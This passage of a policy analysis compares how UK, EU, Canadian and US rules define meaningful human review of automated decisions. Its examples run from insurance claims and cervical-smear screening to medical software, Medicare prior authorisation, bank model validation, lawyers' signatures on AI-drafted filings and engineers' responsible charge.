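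Under a new definition, the law treats a machine as having decided alone if there was "no meaningful human involvement". The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* uses the same phrase in its parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies. Anyone applying those rules must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict things such as a person's behaviour. Heavier reliance on a risk profile makes it harder to say that the official made the decision.

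The police rules also sometimes allow human involvement to come after the decision. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would damage an investigation, the police can omit the safeguards. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

With Parliament's approval, ministers can declare that a particular kind of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to rule out batch signing like Cigna's, or to accept a brief check that a court might have rejected.

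### What the regulator would look for

The ICO has drafted guidance on the new definition. As Leiu summarises it, the person making the decision has to meet four criteria:

1. They review the decision while it can still change, before the organisation applies it to anyone.
2. They are able to alter the outcome.
3. They have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
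4. They take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The first criterion distinguishes human involvement from the human intervention a customer can ask for afterwards. If the family complains and an officer reopens their file in January, they have received one of the four safeguards, but the system still made the original decision alone in November.

The person must do this every time. Leiu says occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The insurer should also keep records of how and when its officers took part.

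None of the four criteria sets a minimum time per file or depends on whether the reviewer finds mistakes. An officer who is well trained, reads everything and has full power to change the result would count as meaningfully involved for the ICO's purposes, even if she caught only one error in ten. That is reasonable if the aim is to establish who made the decision, since people make bad decisions too, but an organisation that passes the test hasn't shown that its reviewer protects anyone.

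The criteria are also provisional. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. In June, the ICO still presented the guidance as a draft in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and said the old version would stay available until the new one was final. The ICO also has to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Leiu expected later in the year. The definition in Article 22A is already law, so organisations can't wait for either document before complying with it.

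### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

The ICO tells employers that they can either involve a person meaningfully, which takes the decision outside the special rules, or automate it and provide the safeguards. It would be easier for an employer to put a person in the process and falsely claim that the involvement is meaningful.

Suppose the claims system handles 200 claims a day and refuses 40. Reviewing all 200 properly, at ten minutes each, takes more than 33 hours of work. If the insurer openly automates the decisions and 5 per cent of the refused customers ask for a person, it has to reopen two files a day, which takes an hour if each needs 30 minutes. An officer who signs all 200 decisions at five seconds each needs about 17 minutes.

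A nominal reviewer saves the insurer more than that hour. An insurer that automates openly has to tell each of the 40 customers what decided their claim, and Leiu notes that repeating a general privacy notice isn't enough. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal overview from an innovation body for London's councils, suggests that this duty to explain may stop many organisations from using their new freedom to automate. An insurer that says its officer decided avoids the duty, as long as nobody checks whether the officer really did.

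When a review is only nominal, nobody considers the customer's claim before the insurer refuses it, and according to the insurer's paperwork, the customer has no right under these rules to have a person consider it afterwards. The customer might have an ordinary complaints process, but would have to discover that the review was a sham before using the stronger rights.

The UK's reform probably reduces the temptation to use a nominal reviewer. Under the old rule, an organisation that fitted none of the three exceptions couldn't lawfully automate a significant decision, so adding a nominal reviewer could let it keep a system it would otherwise have to abandon. Now a nominal reviewer would only spare it the work of providing the safeguards. The old incentive remains nearly as strong for decisions that use health data and other sensitive information.

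It is hard to know how many organisations give in to it. In the ICO's draft assessment, only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10 per cent of large ones. Many businesses describe their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", from which the ICO infers that many systems keep some human involvement. In finance, 55 per cent of firms' uses of AI involved some automated decisions, but only 2 per cent of those were fully autonomous.

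Those figures are largely self-reported. In one survey, 84 per cent of businesses using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. The British employers whose hiring managers probably ignored low-scoring candidates would presumably have reported checking too.

### The parliamentary committee's stricter standard

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement or intervention. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that under the committee's standard, the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission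 and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

Independence goes beyond the ICO's four criteria. An officer who sees "refuse" and then reads the whole file has considered the relevant data, but the recommendation may have influenced how she read it. To meet the committee's standard, the insurer might have to hide the recommendation until she has reached her own view. Experiments with that method have had mixed results, and it didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound study.

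The committee recommended an AI Bill and a new regulator, but its findings are not law. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for the government's reply passed without any commitments.

### The AI Act's duty to oversee

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and many uses in policing. Companies that build or use systems for these purposes have duties whether the system decides alone or advises a person, so an employer can't escape those duties by having a manager sign each rejection.

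Under a narrower exception, a system on the list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does a small preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, so it doesn't apply to software that scores job candidates.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the company that builds the system. It has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and its setting. As appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

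- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it safely.

Being able to notice abnormal behaviour is a demanding requirement, because an officer who sees one claim at a time may be unable to tell that refusals doubled last week. She would probably need figures for the whole system, or a colleague who had them.

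Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The ICO's four criteria don't include support. A trained officer with full authority but only 2.4 minutes for each file would have a good argument that her employer hasn't supported her. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

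Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. Someone on the loop, who watches the system and can stop it, may satisfy both. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. These areas include many of the settings where a false match would do the most harm.

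Having two people check each match helps if they make different mistakes. If each independently spots half of the false matches, only a quarter will get past both. If each also wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the true matches, together they will reject about 4 per cent. That is a sensible trade when a false match can lead to an arrest. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, and the second check is hardly independent if the second person can see the first one's answer.

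These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). So for at least another year, nobody will know how a regulator or court interprets "effectively" in Article 14.

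### Canada's rule for serious decisions

Canada's federal government has used a third arrangement, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, since 2019. Like the AI Act, the directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. Before using a system, the department answers a questionnaire that places it on one of four impact levels, from level I for decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse to level IV for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects.

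The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. This division fits the earlier argument that a person should take responsibility for a decision before it takes effect if its harm can't be undone. It also spares officials from approving thousands of trivial decisions.

The weakness of the "final decision" rule is that a person can make one in five seconds. If a department gives one official 200 level III cases a day, she may comply on paper while the system in effect decides. The directive's other requirements, such as testing and training, would have to prevent that.

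### The claims officer under each test

The claims officer approves or changes 200 recommendations a day, mostly on the basis of the system's summaries, and her manager questions only her overrides. In the alternative, the system pays or refuses claims by itself, except for ten unusual ones that a colleague reads in full. The colleague also watches the system's results and can stop it. The AI Act and the Canadian directive wouldn't cover either arrangement, because the Act's list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims, and the directive applies only to federal bodies. Their rows show how they would apply if they did.

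| Test | Officer with 200 files | Colleague with ten files |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | A person took part in all 200 decisions | The system made 190 decisions alone |
| European regulators' guidance | The system probably made most of the decisions alone, because she doesn't consider all the relevant data | The system made 190 alone, and the insurer needs an exception for them |
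| ICO's draft criteria | Probably the same, so the insurer owes customers the safeguards | The system made 190 alone, which is generally lawful with the safeguards |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Probably a breach, because she lacks the support to oversee the system | Possibly compliant |
| Canada, levels III and IV | Meets the final-decision rule on paper | Not allowed for the 190 |

The tests differ most in how they treat the colleague. She may protect customers better than the officer, because she has time to read and can see when the whole system is going wrong. Her work could count as sufficient oversight under the AI Act. In the UK, the insurer could use the arrangement as long as it told the other 190 customers that a machine had decided and let them ask for a person. Canada's rule for serious decisions would forbid the arrangement, however good the colleague was, but would allow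 the officer's hurried signatures unless another part of the directive prohibited them.

The insurer could make the officer's involvement real by giving her ten minutes and the full file, and by questioning her approvals as closely as her overrides. She would then probably pass the European and British tests for most claims. It wouldn't matter whether the system was wrong once in ten claims or once in a thousand, because the tests are about who made the decision. She would also pass if her overrides did more harm than good. The radiologists in the knee study, for example, were certainly involved, even though they rejected a fifth of the AI's correct answers.

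Accuracy matters more under the AI Act, which ties oversight to risk. If a system rarely made serious mistakes, its maker could argue that lighter supervision was enough, and a regulator could ask for the error rates behind that claim.

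## How medicine and health insurance define the reviewer

The claims officer would fail several of the European, British and Canadian tests mainly because she reviews 200 files a day, yet none of these tests sets a daily limit. US federal rules do set one for people who read cervical smears. Other US rules define the reviewer's job for medical software and health insurance. The rules differ on who may review a case, what they must look at, how many cases they may take on, what they have the power to change, and what record they leave.

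### Cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix. A cytotechnologist, a specialist in examining cells, searches it under a microscope for cancer or changes that could lead to it. Most slides are normal and a few abnormal cells are easy to overlook, so the work resembles the officer's search for ten errors among 200 claims. In 1987 The Wall Street Journal reported that some US laboratories were missing cancers because their staff, often paid by the slide, rushed through far too many. The next year Congress passed a law requiring a limit on the number of slides they could examine.

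The current eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, allows a person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting all the laboratories where they work. They must spread the 100 over at least eight hours, which allows 4.8 minutes a slide, twice what the officer has for a claim. Someone who reads slides for only four hours may examine 50. Laboratories must not treat 100 as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each reader, based on that reader's accuracy, and reconsider it at least every six months.

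The laboratory checks her normal and abnormal results in different ways to find out how accurate she is. She can't report an abnormal slide until a supervisor has confirmed it, which exposes her false alarms. She can clear a normal slide alone, but a colleague with enough experience must re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cases she calls negative before the laboratory reports those results. The sample must include some patients at above-average risk of cervical cancer. The claims officer's manager questions only the officer's overrides, and so can notice unnecessary changes but not the errors the officer missed.

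The second reading corrects only a small share of mistakes. If a reader calls 90 slides negative each working day and is wrong about one in 100 of them, she will wrongly clear about 112 slides in six months. A random tenth of her negatives will include about eleven of those. Correcting them helps eleven patients, but the main benefit is that her supervisor learns how often she misses something and can give her fewer slides.

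When a laboratory finds cancer or a severe abnormality in a patient, it must also recheck any slides from her previous five years that it had reported as normal and still has. If it finds a significant mistake that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor.

The laboratory must also record how many slides each reader examines each day and how many hours she spends on them, and compare her results with those of the laboratory as a whole. It took journalists to discover that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, whereas a smear laboratory's own records would reveal such a pace.

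### When a machine chooses where to look

Roberson (2012), speaking for a cytology society, told a federal advisory committee that the 100-slide rule dates from before automated screening and asked for flexibility to take in new technology. Laboratories can now use a machine that scans a slide and selects the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a slide counts as half a slide toward the limit if the reader looks only at those areas and finds nothing wrong. If she sees something abnormal, she must examine the whole slide, and it then counts as one and a half.

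*Automated Cytology Workload* (Gill, 2012) gives the resulting limits as 200 slides a day on one kind of machine and 170 on another. Reviewing 200 slides in eight hours leaves 2.4 minutes for each, the same pace as the claims officer's. If about one slide in ten needs a full examination, the half-slide rule allows 166 slides a day.

Counting a slide as half makes sense if the machine halves the work without making the reader less careful. Another article in CAP Today disputes that, arguing that people become less accurate and miss more abnormalities as they read more slides, so faster reading cancels out what the machine adds. It argues that the limits for machine-assisted reading are too high for most people and should allow for breaks and time spent at the computer. Gill thought that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers wouldn't be enough.

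More time would not help a reviewer notice evidence that the system never showed her. If the only abnormal cells are in a part of the slide that the machine didn't select, the reader won't see them, however long she studies the parts it did. Likewise, the officer who reads only the system's summary of a claim won't see what the summary leaves out.

The federal figure is a maximum, and states can set lower limits. Proposed New York standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, would limit reviewers to 80 gynaecological slides in a working day of at least eight hours, or six minutes per slide. Any such limit will need revising as machines improve, because it depends on how fast people can read with the equipment they have. Re-examining a sample of negatives should remain useful for longer, because it measures mistakes made by people or machines.

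### Advice that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In December 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
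2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads mammograms, like the AI in the MASAI trial, fails the first condition no matter how well it explains its results. The fourth condition defines the reviewer. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers tell doctors in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built it, what data they used and how it performed in tests. With each of the software's recommendations, the doctor should also see the relevant facts about the patient, including whether any expected information is missing.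 The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

The doctor also needs time to consider other information. The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because it thinks automation bias gets worse without that time. The only paper it cites for this is from 2004. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis therefore counts as a device. So does one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, although the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a similar program that estimates a patient's longer-term risk. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the FDA for still not explaining when a decision is "time critical", and lists AI among the subjects the FDA doesn't address.

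The condition is easiest to apply to software that follows written guidelines. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure. It shows the doctor which guideline it used and how the patient's details match the criteria, so she can look up the guideline and see whether she agrees.

A large AI model reaches its answer through calculations that nobody can follow in that way. Its developer can describe the training data and test results, as the FDA recommends, but the doctor can learn from these only how reliable the model is, not why it recommended this drug for this patient. The FDA says that understanding how the logic applied to the patient will help, but it doesn't make clear whether a model with excellent results and no traceable logic can pass.

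The developer could have the model write out its reasons. If the reasons cite a guideline and a blood test, the doctor can check both, as the claims officer could check a policy clause and a photograph. The doctor can't check the reasons this way when the model has found a pattern that no guideline or published study describes, which is where an AI better than doctors would add most. The test therefore favours software whose advice a doctor could have worked out with more time.

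Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it stays under the FDA's device rules, which require the makers of many devices to submit evidence before selling them. In effect, either the doctor can check each recommendation or the regulator oversees the product. This division of labour is sensible as long as doctors do the checking. But the exemption depends on whether the developer intends the software to let doctors check its recommendations. A hospital could give one doctor 200 recommendations a day from an exempt program, and the test wouldn't require anyone to record whether she opened any of the explanations.

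One exception in the guidance could encourage rubber-stamping. Exempt software ordinarily has to give the doctor a list of options rather than a single answer. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that one, provided it meets the other conditions. This saves the doctor from reading implausible alternatives, but it also lets her accept the recommendation without thinking, when she would at least have to choose from a list.

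### California's law on refusing care

Since January 2025, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) has barred health insurers from letting an AI system or other software tool "deny, delay, or modify" care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the particular clinical issues may make that decision, so a dermatologist's licence alone wouldn't be enough for a dispute about spinal surgery.

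The professional must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's relevant medical history, and their individual circumstances. Cigna's doctors, who signed refusals without opening the files, would not have met that standard. The software can't base its output only on data about groups of patients. Regulators must be able to inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its performance to make it as accurate as possible. The software also must not directly or indirectly harm a patient. No insurer could comply with a literal reading of that rule, because any system that recommends refusals will sometimes contribute to a wrong one.

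The law firm Reed Smith (2024) called SB 1120 "both prescriptive and vague", and its treatment of approvals is an example. The law forbids software to refuse care but doesn't expressly forbid it to approve care. It also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a professional. That could include approvals, but the requirement refers to an older provision that covers only refusals and changes. If insurers may automate approvals, most patients could get a quick yes, and doctors would have more time for the remaining cases. That would be reasonable if wrongly refusing care does much more harm than wrongly paying for it.

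California sets deadlines for insurers but no minimum time that a reviewer must spend on a case. The insurer usually has five business days after it receives the information it needs, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but an insurer with too few doctors can meet them only if each doctor works faster. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), which concentrates on discrimination, adds no limit on how many cases a reviewer can handle per day.

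The strongest part of the Californian rules may be the refusal letter. It must state the clinical reasons and the criteria the insurer used, and the copy for the patient's doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A reviewer who may soon have to defend a refusal to another doctor has a good reason to read the file before refusing. The family with the flooded house also wanted somebody they could ask, but the law covers only health care.

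Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also limit how far insurers can leave refusals of care to AI. Like California's law, they are based on the idea that a qualified person should make the decision.

### Medicare's pilot

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, includes private plans and a traditional program. For the private plans, federal guidance already called for health professionals to take part in decisions about medical necessity, though Reed Smith thought California's law went further. In traditional Medicare, doctors had rarely needed approval before treating patients. But on 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR in six states, where doctors now need advance approval for services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back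 pain.

Private technology companies handle the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that a human clinician must review every refusal. But CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. A company therefore earns more if its clinician agrees with a recommended refusal than if she overrules it.

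CMS has two safeguards against this. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and it earns less overall if it scores badly on quality. The penalty for lost appeals is weak if few people appeal. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests and 5 per cent of the patients appeal, the rate Cigna expected. Even if all five win, the company loses five payments and can keep the other 95. The safeguards therefore depend heavily on whether the quality scores pick up wrong refusals that nobody contests.

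The first months went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained letters in which the agency confronted four of the six companies. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though the company was supposed to decide within three. It told the Arizona company that no decision letters had gone out. In March, it questioned the Washington company about blank or incomplete letters and a pattern of refusals.

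The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company said its problems were technical and hadn't affected the clinical reviews. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026), who writes for the group that sued, sees widespread delays, refusals and reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious and notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

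The best evidence on the pilot's effects is a study in the medical journal JAMA, described in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The researchers used health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot began. In its first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15 per cent fewer of the steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

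Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the key question was whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and that the researchers couldn't yet answer it. Some of the fall in treatments could come from refusals, some from delays, and some from doctors who decided not to request approval. Because the study counted treatments rather than reviews, it can't show how often clinicians rejected the AI's advice, how long they spent on each file or whether their changes were right. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that members of Congress wanted more information from CMS. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, though opponents in Congress could try to stop it through the next spending bill.

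### Conditions of work or a qualified name

| Question | Cervical smears | FDA's test for exempt software | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may review? | A qualified cytotechnologist, with a supervisor for abnormal slides | A health professional of the kind the software is meant for | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues |
| What must they look at? | The slide, or at first only the areas a machine selects | Nothing in particular, but the basis of the advice must be available | The doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances |
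| How many cases, or how much time? | At most 100 slides in no less than eight hours, or fewer under a personal limit | Enough time to review the basis, with no figure | No limit on cases, and deadlines for the insurer |
| What can they change? | Can clear a slide alone, but not report an abnormal one | Can accept or reject the advice | Can approve, change or refuse the care |
| What record do they leave? | Slides, hours and the results of second readings | None required by the test | Written reasons for a refusal, with a name and direct number |

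Only the smear rules regulate the reviewer's work itself. SB 1120 goes part of the way by specifying what the professional must consider and making them easy to find afterwards. The FDA's test regulates the software, and the doctor's employer decides how she spends her working day. Medicare requires a clinician to review every refusal but doesn't limit the workload, so a clinician could comply while reviewing ten refusals a day or 500.

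It is less clear whether any of these definitions improves decisions. Schlicker and colleagues, who tested physicians with a failing AI, suggest two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their physicians did not meet the first standard even while the AI was working well, and did not meet the second once the AI began to fail. So even a medically trained reviewer with the evidence and enough time may not improve on the AI.

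To apply either standard to SB 1120, California would need to know how often insurers' doctors reverse a recommended refusal and how often those reversals are right. The law requires insurers to review their software's performance but not to publish those figures. An insurer could comply while its doctors corrected almost nothing, and patients would have no way to tell.

The smear rules have better support, because heavier workloads are associated with more missed abnormalities. This justifies having a limit, but it doesn't show that 100 is the right limit or that the 1988 law reduced deaths from cervical cancer. The rules' main advantage is the evidence they produce about each reader. If a laboratory's staff start missing abnormal cells, the second readings should reveal it within months, and the supervisor must then reduce their workload if necessary.

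## How finance, legal practice, engineering and the military define the reviewer

A smear laboratory measures the accuracy of each person who reads slides. Large American banks have long measured the accuracy of the model instead, so the person assigned to question it may never see a customer's file. Lawyers are responsible for whatever they sign, engineers for designs they are supposed to have directed, and military commanders for the decision to use a weapon. Most of these rules are older than any AI that could outperform the professional, and some work much better than others when AI can.

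### Independent validation in US banks

A bank's model might estimate the chance that a borrower will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks how to guard against models that are wrong or that staff misuse. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, relied on "effective challenge", meaning that objective, informed people should look for a model's limitations and be able to get it changed. These reviewers needed the competence to find problems, enough influence to make others act, and pay and careers that didn't suffer when they reported bad news.

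These validators had to be reasonably independent of the people who built and used the model. They examined its design and data, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts 100 defaults among 5,000 farm loans, but 200 farmers default. A validator can see that the model underestimates the risk of farm loans, even if she couldn't have identified any of those farmers in advance. She doesn't have to judge borrowers better than the model does, whereas the claims officer has to be more accurate than her system, at least on the claims she changes.

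Under SR 11-7, banks were also to record overrides and study how they turned out. If staff overrode a model often, or their overrides consistently improved on it, the model often needed rebuilding. Green recommends much the same for government agencies. The approach works well when overrides share a cause, such as a drought the model ignores, but less well for one-off surprises like Meehl's broken leg.

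Validation has a blind spot too, because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The replacement, published by the Federal Reserve as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents the agencies withdrew at the same time, including one from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies that issued the new guidance, said the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

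The new guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, quotes the agencies' reason, that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and complains that bankers must now work out for themselves how to handle them. Other kinds of AI remain covered, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. So the guidance applies to a conventional program that scores loan applicants on twenty facts, but not to a language model that reads their bank statements and recommends a refusal. The language model is probably harder to test and more likely to behave unexpectedly. The bank must still obey lending laws, but for these systems it has lost the most detailed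 official account of what an independent check should involve.

### Named managers in the UK

British financial regulators hold individual senior managers responsible for the areas they run. After the 2008 financial crisis, senior bankers could often say that they hadn't known what was happening below them. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 for banks and extended to insurers in 2018, was meant to make that excuse harder. The regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they have to prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job.

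In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB had checked those assurances properly. Regulators also fined the bank £48.65 million. No AI was involved, but a manager who accepts a developer's claim that its AI system is 99 per cent accurate could make the same mistake.

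The regulator has since asked banks that use approved internal models to give a senior manager overall responsibility for the risks of their models, in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). That manager needn't validate anything personally. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the wider regime, for example by requiring advance approval for fewer appointments, but they did not propose dropping the principle of naming a responsible person.

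This helps to explain why, as Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, said in May 2026 that it was more important to keep overall accountability. A senior manager has power over the whole system, unlike the claims officer.

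If supervisors accepted a human in the loop as proof of good governance, an anxious manager could cheaply show that she had taken reasonable steps by hiring a few more officers. If they don't accept it, she needs evidence of how the whole arrangement performs. But the regime gives the family with the flooded house very little directly, because the manager answers to the regulator and not to them. Regulators have also fined few senior managers, so the threat may feel remote. It is unclear how much a manager must understand about a large AI model before she can reasonably rely on it.

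### The lawyer who signs

A lawyer who files a document in court can't pass responsibility for it upwards in the same way. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one lawyer must sign every filing made for a client. Whoever signs or files it certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments have a proper basis and that the factual claims are supported by evidence or are likely to be. A court can fine a lawyer who breaks the rule, or impose other penalties sufficient to deter a repetition, and must normally hold the lawyer's firm jointly responsible.

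The rule applies even to paragraphs that a junior colleague or a computer wrote. The American Bar Association (ABA) applied similar principles to AI in Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). The opinion isn't binding, but most states base their professional rules on the ABA's model. Before giving a court anything produced with AI, lawyers must review the analysis and citations and correct any mistakes, including omissions of important cases and misleading arguments.

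Outside court, the opinion is more flexible, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. If a client wants summaries of 1,000 contracts, a lawyer who has read a smaller set and found the tool's summaries of them accurate doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. This resembles what a bank's validator does. But lawyers can't rely on AI alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim, because those tasks require a lawyer's own judgement. Lawyers can also bill the client for time spent reviewing a draft, so a careful review doesn't have to cost the firm money, whereas it would cost the insurer.

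*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) shows how a court treats someone who signs without checking. A Wyoming family blamed a house fire on a hoverboard bought from Walmart. One of their lawyers, Rudwin Ayala, used his firm's in-house AI system to add case law to a motion about what evidence the jury should hear. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motion didn't exist.

The judge fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. He also fined two other lawyers, T. Michael Morgan and Taly Goody, $1,000 each. Neither had used the AI or checked the motion, but it carried their electronic signatures, and the judge held that they could not delegate the duty that came with signing.

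Any of the three could have caught the problem in minutes by looking up nine citations in a legal database. They didn't need special insight into AI or to be better at legal research than the system. But looking up a citation catches only invented cases. If an AI cites a real case for something the court never decided, the lawyer has to read the judgment to find out. Every citation may also be correct even though the AI has missed a case that would defeat the argument, and only a lawyer who knows the subject or searches independently will notice the omission.

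Such penalties may not work well. Lawyers had known about invented citations since 2023, when a New York court fined two lawyers in the widely reported *Mata v. Avianca*. A few months after the Wyoming decision, a federal judge in Alabama concluded in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Courts learn of a mistake only when somebody notices it, so nobody knows what share of lawyers check properly. Still, the judge and the opposing lawyer have reason to look up citations, whereas nobody outside the insurer routinely rereads a refused claim.

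### Responsible charge in engineering

Engineers have a stricter standard for signing off on work. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer puts a seal on the plans for a bridge or a water system, and state laws generally allow this only if the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work. The national council of state licensing boards defines the term in its model law as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) describes it as active engagement from conception to completion, and says an engineer who reviews drawings only after others have finished them doesn't meet the standard.

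The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, shows why a late look at the drawings may not be enough. In the original design, each long steel rod held up both walkways, one above the other. The fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so the lower walkway hung from the beams of the upper one, roughly doubling the load on the upper connections. The change looked minor, and the engineers' firm approved the drawings without anyone calculating whether those connections could bear the load. Missouri later revoked the licences of the engineer who had sealed the structural plans and the project engineer who worked under him.

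The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has applied the idea to AI. The board issues opinions on the facts of individual cases but has no power over licences. In Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an engineer used one AI tool to draft a report on groundwater pollution and another to help produce plans for changes to the site. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing its main facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a high-level review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required.

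The board didn't object to the use of AI as such. It accepted the engineer's checking of the report, though it criticised the engineer for putting the client's confidential information into a public tool. But it found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans. Because the engineer checked the plans only superficially, the case doesn't settle whether a thorough check at the end would have been enough.

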